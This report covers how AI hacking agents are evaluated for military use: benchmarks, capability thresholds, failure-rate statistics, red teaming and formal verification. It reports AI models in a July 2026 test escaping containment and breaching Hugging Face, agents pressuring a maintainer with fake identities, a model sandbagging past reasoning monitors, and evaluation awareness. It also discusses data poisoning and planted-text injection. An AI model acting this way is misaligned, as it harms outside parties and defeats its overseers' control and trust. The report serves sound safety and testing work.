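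Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" tier. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are at best a rough guide to how often a model will succeed.

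GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article discussing OpenAI's published figures. The best score in May was 17%, though the two tests may have used different budgets and tools.

Open-weight models are some months behind closed ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models together with the UK institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others on ExploitBench, another test of building an attack from a given flaw. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor performed similarly to Mythos 5, a strong closed model, on three new ranges with stronger defences, although neither model completed the institute's hardest range. K3.1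 Pro's weights became public in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. An enemy can therefore download a model with this level of ability instead of stealing the commander's agent.

| Test | Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (range) | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 runs; median $168 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Published December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs; median $429 |
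| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Published December 2026 | No successful runs |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% average success (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27%) |
| ExploitGym (single exploits) | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% |
| ExploitGym | Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 157 of 898 tasks |
| The Last Ones (range) | Claude Mythos, newer version | Spring 2026 | 6 of 10 runs; limit of 100 million tokens |

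### Comparing models with people

An AI system's score is more informative when compared with a human score. The best comparison has experts attempt the same tasks with the same tools, but this is expensive, so evaluators often estimate human performance instead. For example, the institute estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours to complete The Last Ones.

Such estimates let evaluators express a model's ability as a length of task, usually called a time horizon. They sort tasks by how long they take a skilled human, then find the length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Suppose a model succeeds on 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate. Horizons are also measured in human working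 time, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is how long the model took and doesn't show how long a person would need.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the doubling time is D months, then after t months the horizon is 2^(t/D) times as long. The UK institute earlier estimated a doubling time of about eight months for cyber tasks, close to the seven months that METR, a non-profit evaluator, found for software engineering. By spring 2026 the institute's estimate had fallen, so the best current estimate is below eight months.

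The difference matters greatly to anyone deciding how long an authorisation should last. Suppose the commander's superiors approve a class of agents for two years based on one evaluation, and the unit always uses the latest model. By the end, the horizon would be 8 times as long with a doubling time of eight months (2^3), or 64 times as long with a doubling time of four months (2^6). In both cases, the evaluation would be out of date well before the approval expired.

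A horizon is also hard to measure once models solve nearly every task, because the method depends on tasks that they fail. Zero Energy can no longer distinguish between the two Astra models by success rate, only by time and cost. Evaluators need longer tasks and an estimate of how long each would take a person.

### A threshold that triggers action

Measuring a system's capabilities protects people only if someone has committed to act on the results. Some frameworks base the threshold for action on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Others use estimated risk, which is what people care about but is very hard to calculate. The Frontier Model Forum finds that capability thresholds, which lie between these two, are the most common.

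In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" capability threshold. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach it. The company responded with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Acting before a model is confirmed to have reached the threshold is sensible, because waiting for proof would leave the model lightly guarded in the meantime.

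Vague wording can still undermine a threshold. One of Meta's thresholds covers the automated compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", and gives full patching as an example of best practice. The Zero Energy range follows many best practices, but it is small and was missing recent patches. A company whose model solved it could argue either way about whether the model had crossed a threshold like Meta's. The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what counts as best practice, or as "significant" help to an attacker. Evaluators could avoid much of this argument by naming the test in advance, for example "solves this range in any of ten runs with 100 million tokens each".

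The commander needs two thresholds. An agent below the lower one is too weak to be launched, and the unit must hold an agent above the higher one under tighter security. The companies' safety thresholds are upper thresholds, because no safety policy requires a company to make its model good at hacking.

### Scores that mislead

A benchmark is contaminated when its answers, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. The usual sign is a high score on old tasks and a much lower one on new tasks of the same kind. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on recent vulnerabilities. Contamination could explain much of that gap, but so could harder tasks in the newer set. Evaluators can test which explanation is likelier by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If their scores barely drop on the newer set, contamination is the likelier explanation.

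Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to detect and could lead a model to hide its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught by systems that monitor its written reasoning. This evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that the model does so unprompted. Signs in the data would include remarks about being tested, failures on tasks easier than those the model usually solves, and a jump in scores when evaluators remove clues that the situation is artificial. Remarks about being tested are becoming a less dependable sign, because OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning.

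Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of restraint. After the incident described below, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its assigned scope. noze reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, scored 48.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. Yet in the UK institute's simulations, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since the set-ups differed and Astra's training may have taught it to behave well in situations that resemble the incident. Astra may also have recognised only one of the two as a test. The commander's staff should not rely on the 0.0% score until they have tried many variations of the test, including some that look nothing like the original.

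A model may also mistake a real network for a game and do things there that it would otherwise avoid, so test awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is.

### The July 2026 incident

Evaluators who switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability are left with a strong attacker and much less to restrain it.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and ran the tests in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers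 to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Willison notes that when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

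OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the break-in. It contacted Hugging Face the next day and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company added some protections and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

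OpenAI first tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow research. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Its longer-term plan requires high-risk code to run inside separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that tests depend on, and extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluation. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

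OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for a past incident than for the next one. The new rule on pausing may matter more than the added monitoring, because in June OpenAI received an alert and let the run continue.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK institute discovered an incident of its own. It had given agents internet access during a range exercise so that they could work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

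Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute also cannot be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### What a test facility needs

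OpenAI's models broke through their containment, while the institute's agents used a connection they had been given. A facility therefore needs both strong barriers and good rules about what to allow through them. Most of the requirements below follow from past failures.

- Independent barriers. If one fails, the next should still hold, and services shared by both sides of a barrier count as part of it. The staff should attack these barriers themselves before each new generation of models, since a barrier that held last year's model may not hold this year's.

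- A local substitute for the internet. Agents need software packages and reference material, which the facility can copy inside. The UK institute now treats live internet access as something that evaluators must actively justify.

- Tasks that somebody has checked. In some of the institute's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits. Nor had anyone told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their access. Correct instructions would help, but they are not enough, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

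- A clean start for each run. If one agent can leave tools or messages for another, evaluators are no longer measuring a single agent, and their success rates are wrong.

- Live monitoring by people with authority to stop a run. General security monitoring caught the institute's incident, after three days of activity. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, which suggests that the delay lay in noticing.

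- Secure storage for the unguarded model. A thief who took it would not have to defeat any safeguards.

- A plan for outsiders. The facility may have to warn a stranger that its agent is in their network, preserve the evidence and help with the repair. It should have an AI model ready that will analyse attack data without refusing.

Some of these requirements make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look things up as a real attacker would, and a simulated website may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Evaluators can partly compensate by building better imitations, which takes skilled labour.

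Computing power is a fairly small part of the cost. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff time costs far more. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If ten experts each spent 20 hours on a single range to provide a human comparison, that would take 200 hours of scarce labour.

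Much of this spending also has to be repeated. The UK institute took five months to build Zero Energy, with help from a security company and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Astra models solved it the first time they were tested. The range is still useful for testing weaker models, but the institute needs a harder range to measure the next strong model. A defence ministry would also have to add live defenders and realistic copies of enemy networks, then update those copies as the enemy changed its networks.

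Skipping the safety work can also delay evaluations. After its incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and rebuilt its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It was ready to resume most evaluations only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical, about four weeks earlier.

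## Estimating how often a system fails, in ordinary use and under attack

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is strong evidence that it can break into a well-built network but weak evidence about how often it would fail in use. A system that fails in one run out of five would still complete 12 runs without a failure about 7% of the time (0.8^12). The commander needs to know the agent's failure rate, and estimating that usefully takes many more trials than showing what the agent can do.

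### How defence testers proceed

The main US guidance is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development. These teams start by checking that each requirement is testable in principle, and the Department now also wants them to check that an adequate set of tests is feasible in practice. Suppose the commander's staff write that the agent may attack a machine outside the convoy network in at most one mission in 1,000. As explained below, showing this would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasted three days, like the mission, the trials would take almost 25 years on a single cyber range.

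A requirement can also be easy to test but wrong. The Department imagines a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, the developer will train the detector to avoid missing any, and it may give so many false alarms that troops can't use it.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force study that found the old test sequence unsuited to AI, describes an early version of the same problem. Speakers repeatedly told the committee that requirements should reflect what operators need, but acknowledged that complete requirements were hard to write for software whose performance could change with every update. The committee also worried that if requirements were too narrow, the Air Force might reject a system for missing one tightly defined target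 even though it did better than expected.

Engineers next run developmental tests, first on the trained model alone, then on the subsystem that contains it, then on the whole system, and finally on the system in its mission. Traditionally, they test under a set of conditions, such as several distances and light levels, and estimate performance in between. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know from physics where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. Nobody has a comparable theory of where a trained model will suddenly fail. The Department of Defense concludes that the traditional method makes such models look more predictable than they are, so it asks testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

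Before operational tests with real users, officials hold a readiness review. The Department expects them to ask whether the system has ever behaved unexpectedly, in what conditions and why, and how the test team would detect and stop a repeat. They will also look for cases where a small change in conditions made performance much worse. Autonomous weapons go through another review before troops receive them, and the evidence must include a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

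After each retraining, testers do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to find out whether the change broke anything. The National Academies committee considered this necessary even for models that do not learn in the field, as most did not at the time. It wanted designers, testers and operators to work together throughout a system's life, much more closely than they do for ordinary weapons. However, regression tests will not reveal a failure that an update creates in conditions nobody tested before.

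This guidance is better suited to a system that recognises vehicles than to the commander's agent. The Department of Defense described testing of generative AI, which produces text and code, as "still in its infancy" and left most of the subject to later editions.

### What a clean record proves

One statistical method works for any system, however erratic its behaviour, as long as the trials are independent of one another and resemble real use.

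Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

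*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose a targeting system identifies 300 vehicles in trials without a mistake. The testers can then claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/300, or 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would produce a clean record only about one time in twenty. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it is 1%, an army that uses the system on 1,000 targets should expect about ten errors. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean trials.

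| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Errors that rate would cause in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 220 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 72 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

(The first two rows use the exact equation, because 3/*n* is slightly too high for small *n*.)

The commander's staff had 40 logs in which the agent halted on time. Those logs alone are consistent with the agent overrunning in one mission out of 14. Engineers can compensate for the small number of logs by reading the timer's code, but the number of trials matters much more when they assess the model's behaviour.

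Running large numbers of trials is expensive but feasible. At the median cost and duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million in computing and take 53 years on one range, or a little over six months on 100 copies. A defence ministry could afford that for an important system, but could hardly do so for every update.

If the testers see one failure, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and if they see two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*. A team with one failure in 300 trials can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, it would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

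After a failure, a team may fix the fault, discard the record and start again. That is legitimate if the fix works, because the team is then testing a different system. But if the failure rate is 1% and none of the fixes does anything, each new series of 300 trials still has a 5% chance of producing no failures. After 14 series, the team has about an even chance of having at least one with no failures. Anyone who reviews the result should ask how many series came before it.

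### How the count goes wrong

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Trials on a cyber range often aren't independent. Suppose the staff run the agent 300 times, 30 times on each of ten network layouts. If the layout completely determines whether the agent fails, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

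In less extreme cases, a common correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs on each layout and *r* is the correlation between two runs on the same layout. With 30 runs per layout and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials count as only about 44 independent trials, and the bound is about 7%. A record with no failures contains no information about *r*, because every result is the same, so the staff would have to guess it from near misses or from similar systems. They would do better to build more layouts and run the agent fewer times on each.

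Real missions also differ from trials. Suppose 5% of missions involve something that no trial included, such as an address that has recently changed hands. The trials put a bound of 1% on the failure rate only for the other 95% of missions. If the agent always failed in the untested 5%, its overall failure rate could be nearly 6% (0.95 × 1% + 5%). More trials of the same kind could not bring this figure below 5%, because they would leave out the same conditions.

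Clean trials of one version of a model are evidence about the next version only if the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, and a developer who retrains a model usually can't show that. Suppose a supplier updates a model every month and the army runs 300 trials on each version without a failure. After a year the army will have run 3,600 trials, but if each update might have introduced new failures, its upper bound on the current version's failure rate is still 1%.

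Failures can also go unnoticed. Range software might record every connection the agent makes but miss a command relayed through a permitted server to a forbidden one. If staff notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. They can estimate this share by staging failures and counting how many the log reviewers catch.

A failure rate treats all failures alike, so an agent that wastes an hour on an empty server counts the same as one that shuts down a hospital. The Department of Defense warns that the size and timing of a trained model's errors are unpredictable, and that a model may occasionally be wildly wrong. The staff should define serious failures separately and set a much lower limit on their rate, though they will probably not be able to show by counting failures that a system meets that limit.

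### Evidence that trials cannot supply

Testers have three main ways to go beyond counting live trials, and all of them depend on assumptions that the testers need to defend.

A team that can't drive a vehicle past a camera 30,000 times can render 30,000 simulated scenes overnight. The team is assuming that the system fails in the simulator whenever it would fail in reality. It can check this by running the same scenarios both ways, but if 50 live trials all agree with their simulated counterparts, the rate of disagreement could still be as high as 6% (3/50). That is 600 times the 1-in-10,000 failure rate that the simulation was supposed to show. The team therefore needs another reason to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics. Engineers have that for the flight of a shell, but much less of it for the way an enemy administrator sets up a network. US policy requires officials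 to accredit a simulation for a specific use, so a simulator approved for flight training would need new accreditation before anyone used it to test target recognition.

Prior evidence, such as a record from an earlier version, can reduce the number of new trials needed. A statistician might count each old trial as some fraction of a new one, based on a judgement about how much the update changed. Suppose the previous version had 700 trials without a failure and the new one has 300. If the old trials count in full, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% (3/1,000). If they count as half, it is about 0.46%, and if they are ignored, it is 1%. With a long enough record, even a small fraction can outweigh the new results. Thirty thousand old trials at one-tenth weight count for ten times as much as 300 new ones. The team should settle the fraction before it sees the new results, and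 should let somebody outside the programme challenge it.

The third method is to search for failures. An automated search starts with an ordinary scenario and measures how close the system came to failing. It then changes the scenario slightly, keeps changes that bring the system closer to failure, and repeats. The Department of Defense recommends such searches for finding failures that lie between the points of a traditional test plan, but notes that all the tools for automating them rely on an accredited simulator. The *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, predicts that a search would find failures such as those caused by weak GPS signals far more cheaply than field trials. It describes the software as fairly mature, but lists jamming, spoofing and loss of sensors, the conditions that matter most in a war, as next steps.

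A search can prove that a failure exists, but it does not give a failure rate. Suppose a search reveals that the commander's agent misjudges who owns a server whenever several customers share it, and then attacks the wrong customer 30% of the time. To calculate how much this fault adds to the failure rate, the staff need to know how often missions involve such a server. If 2% of missions do, the fault adds 0.6 percentage points (0.02 × 0.30). In ordinary use, the staff might estimate that 2% from surveys of similar networks. In a war, an enemy who learns about the fault can raise the percentage by putting shared servers wherever the agent is likely to look.

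### When an enemy chooses the conditions

To calculate an average failure rate, the tester multiplies how often each kind of condition occurs by how often the system fails in it, then adds up the results. An enemy changes how often the conditions occur.

Suppose a system that recognises vehicles makes only one mistake in a million in ordinary use, but always mistakes a truck for a bus if the truck carries a certain painted pattern. The pattern hardly ever appears by chance, so the system could easily pass 30,000 trials without an error. If an enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the error rate for those trucks becomes 100%. The trials were honest and the average was correct for ordinary use, but under attack the risk depends on the worst condition the enemy can find and create. The *White paper* states that validation only under normal conditions "provides no evidence"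 about behaviour once an adversary is present.

Under attack, errors can also happen all at once. Ten random mistakes over 1,000 targets would probably happen in different places on different days. But if a thousand drones run the same model, an attacker who finds one pattern that fools it can fool all of them in the same hour.

Attackers can cause failures by tampering with training data (data poisoning) so that the system learns something false. They can also change the physical scene with decoys, camouflage or printed patterns, or manipulate the input after it leaves the scene by interfering with a sensor or altering data on its way to the model. For the commander's agent, the most obvious manipulated input is text that the enemy leaves on its own machines.

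Poisoning is especially hard to test for because an attacker can design it to evade the tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gives the example of an attacker who gets into the store of data used for retraining. The attacker could make the model perform worse in one environment while it continues to do well on test ranges. The poisoned model would then pass regression tests on those ranges. The National Academies committee noted in 2023 that giving a model more data from the field usually improves it but also gives an enemy a chance to corrupt it, and that the danger is greatest if nobody notices.

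Such attacks may be less dangerous than they look. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with full knowledge of the model and complete control over its input. In the field, the printed pattern has to work from a moving vehicle, at an unknown angle, in glare or rain. The attacker may not know which model the vehicle runs. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attackers can achieve and says nobody knows how close they would get to it in practice.

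A system might fail once in 10,000 times in ordinary use and nine times in ten under laboratory attack, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often it would fail on a battlefield. A more useful claim would include how often a team of attackers made the system fail, along with the team's skill, access, time and budget.

### What SABER is testing

SABER was designed to produce evidence of this kind. The Pentagon tests the cybersecurity of its systems in six phases, ending in a full adversarial assessment. In March 2025, SABER's programme manager reported that the Pentagon had only rough versions of the first three phases for attacks on AI (Bastian, 2025). It also lacked suitable tools, tested tactics, a place to practise and rules for certifying a red team.

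Some of this may be overstated, since an earlier DARPA programme, GARD, had already developed ways to evaluate attacks on machine vision. SABER adds the attempt to attack a complete system in conditions close to real use. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian's complaint that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also target the sensors, data links, training data or terrain.

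Three groups take part. Outside researchers develop attack techniques, and one of these teams combines them in a toolkit. "Blue" teams lend AI systems they have already built. A government team plans the exercises, attacks the blue teams' systems with the toolkit, and assesses the damage. The researchers include BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced that it was leading work on physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

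The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months trying to reduce the average speed of a self-driving off-road vehicle. It then spends nine months trying to make helicopter-style drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing techniques, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. The last two months are for writing up.

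The rules are fairly realistic. The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model. It may hack into a vehicle's computer to alter what the AI perceives, but it may not take over the steering, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. This comparison could be the most valuable result, because it would show how much harder attacks become when an army keeps its models secret.

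DARPA scores the red team with the formula

effectiveness = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective attack. The target is a 40% improvement on the baseline by the fourth experiment.

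The score can rise even if the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for speed, 0.25 for time and 0.25 for cost. In the baseline experiment, the attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its normal speed, and its time and cost are both 0.6, so the score is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the team later cuts the time and cost to 0.2 each, the score rises to 1/0.5, or 2.0, which meets the 40% target. A cheaper and faster attack is a danger because an enemy can use it more often, but an official who has to authorise the vehicle would want the three numbers separately. Bastian's slides also call the inverse of the score a proxy for risk, which is confusing because the inverse falls as attacks get better.

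No results were public by early December 2026. By then, the red team should have completed three of its experiments on the ground vehicle if the 24 months began in February 2026, when DARPA announced BAE Systems' contract, or two if they began in May, when Kitware announced its contract. With a February start, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027. Detailed results may never be published, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance at the secret level or above and DARPA must approve any publication.

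Even good results would apply only to some of the systems that need assurance. SABER excludes generative AI, so it will provide no direct evidence about hacking agents like the commander's. It is also not meant to improve defences, although the red team will share its findings with the blue teams. Bastian argues that tactics that work on the ground vehicle and the drone should also work on new battlefield systems, because the two differ enough in sensors, movement and viewpoint. That is a reasonable hope, but two systems are a small sample.

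### When a red team finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. When a team fails to break the system, the result applies only to the version and setting it tested, and depends on the team's skills, tools, access and time.

The 3/*n* rule does not help here. Fifty failed attacks do not put a 6% limit on the enemy's chance of success, because the red team tried the attacks it could think of rather than a random sample of those the enemy will try. The earlier experiment in which researchers defeated 12 published defences is a warning, since those defences had done well against attacks that were not designed specifically to beat them.

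A failed attack tells the staff more if the team was likely to find any flaw that existed. The organisers can estimate this likelihood by planting flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. If the commander's staff initially think there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious flaw of a certain kind, and the team finds 80% of planted flaws but no real one, they should lower that chance to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2, divided by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5). If the team finds only 30% of planted flaws, they should lower it only to about 41%. The calculation assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, but a backdoor hidden by a hostile intelligence service is probably harder to find.

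For some attacks, nobody knows how to search competently. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund regular exercises in which experts try to compromise AI systems at leading companies, but leaves open how a red team should test for poisoning of the vast text collections used in a model's first stage of training. A red-team report that finds no problems is therefore almost no evidence that a commercial model is free of backdoors planted this way. The paper also notes that too few people have the right mix of skills. Ordinary red teams know how to break into a network but usually not how to attack a model, while specialists in attacking models may lack the methods of a hostile state.

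Teams may also attack too little of the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teams look for flaws in the model and neglect its interaction with users and other software. A team that sends the commander's agent a thousand misleading chat messages learns little about what happens when the agent reads a planted file, runs a command from it, and gets the command past the address filter.

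A successful attack is stronger evidence of weak defenses when the attacking team is less capable. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team could use only publicly available tools for its simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. If a team with such limits breaks in, better-equipped enemies almost certainly can too, but defenders learn very little about those enemies if the team fails.

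Failed attacks become weaker evidence that a system is secure as time passes and enemies devise new methods. NIST favours competitions in which many people attack the same defences, since a large group is likely to try methods that a single team would miss.

In the commander's table, the claim that planted text does not redirect the agent had weak support. The staff could strengthen that support a little by recording exactly what the red team did. For example, they might write, "Six people who knew the agent's design spent three weeks trying to redirect version 7 with text on range machines, and failed. The same six people found eight of ten planted flaws." The official who authorises the mission can compare that effort with what the enemy could probably manage, and ask for another attempt if version 8 arrives before the launch.

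## Proofs about software and inspection of a model's internals

Even if a red team attacks the commander's address filter fifty times without success, the next attack may work. But the filter is a short piece of ordinary code, so engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every input the specification covers, provided that certain stated assumptions are true.

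### Proving that a filter works

Suppose the filter holds a list *L* of authorised addresses, and the agent sends it commands one at a time. The filter looks up each command's destination in *L*. If the address is there, the filter opens the connection and adds the address to a log. If not, it discards the command. The staff want to prove that the log never contains an address outside *L*, whatever the agent sends.

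They can use induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

- Before the first command the log is empty, so it contains no unauthorised address.
- Suppose the log is clean after *k* commands. The address in command *k* + 1 is either in *L* or not. If it is, the filter adds an authorised address. If it isn't, the filter adds nothing. The log stays clean either way.

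The log is therefore clean after one command, then after two, and so on for any number. Testing could never cover every sequence, because the older internet address format allows 2^32 addresses (about 4.3 billion), which gives about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of destinations for just two commands.

The proof assumes that *L* does not change during the mission, that every connection goes through the filter, and that the address the filter reads is the one the computer then contacts. If an agent found a way to edit the list, the proof would be useless even though every step in it was still correct. The specification is also too weak, because a filter that discards every command satisfies it. The staff need a second property, that authorised commands get through. Proving both properties would still leave the hospital's address on the list.

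Proofs about real programs are far too long to check by eye. Engineers write them in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, which accepts a proof only if a small trusted program called a kernel confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model can try again, so nobody has to trust the model.

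### The software around the model

Until recently, proving software correct took too much work for almost everyone. The usual benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs apart. Verifying it took 20 person-years, a figure cited in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its main proofs have about 165,000, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), computer scientist Donaldson's account of two decades in the field. When the developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took around a person-year, which is too much work for any army to repeat on software that changes every month.

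In mid-2025, AI was not much help in proving properties of software. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the best model on one benchmark produced successful proofs for 3.6% of tasks, with one attempt at each. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

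The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to try to crash it. It turned each test into a claim that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

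Fifteen people signed the announcement. If all of them had worked on nothing else for four weeks, the project would have taken a little over one person-year, or about half a person-week per library, excluding computing and any earlier work on tools. This effort isn't directly comparable with seL4's, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. Claude proved the stronger kind of claim for the Linux kernel's zlib compression code. Theorem's *lf-lean* estimates that AI made another project, a verified translation from Rocq to Lean, about 350 times faster than doing it by hand.

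Even if these figures are several times too generous, the change matters for offensive systems, mainly because their software gets updated. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If so, the commander's staff could ask for a new proof with each version of the filter and the timer.

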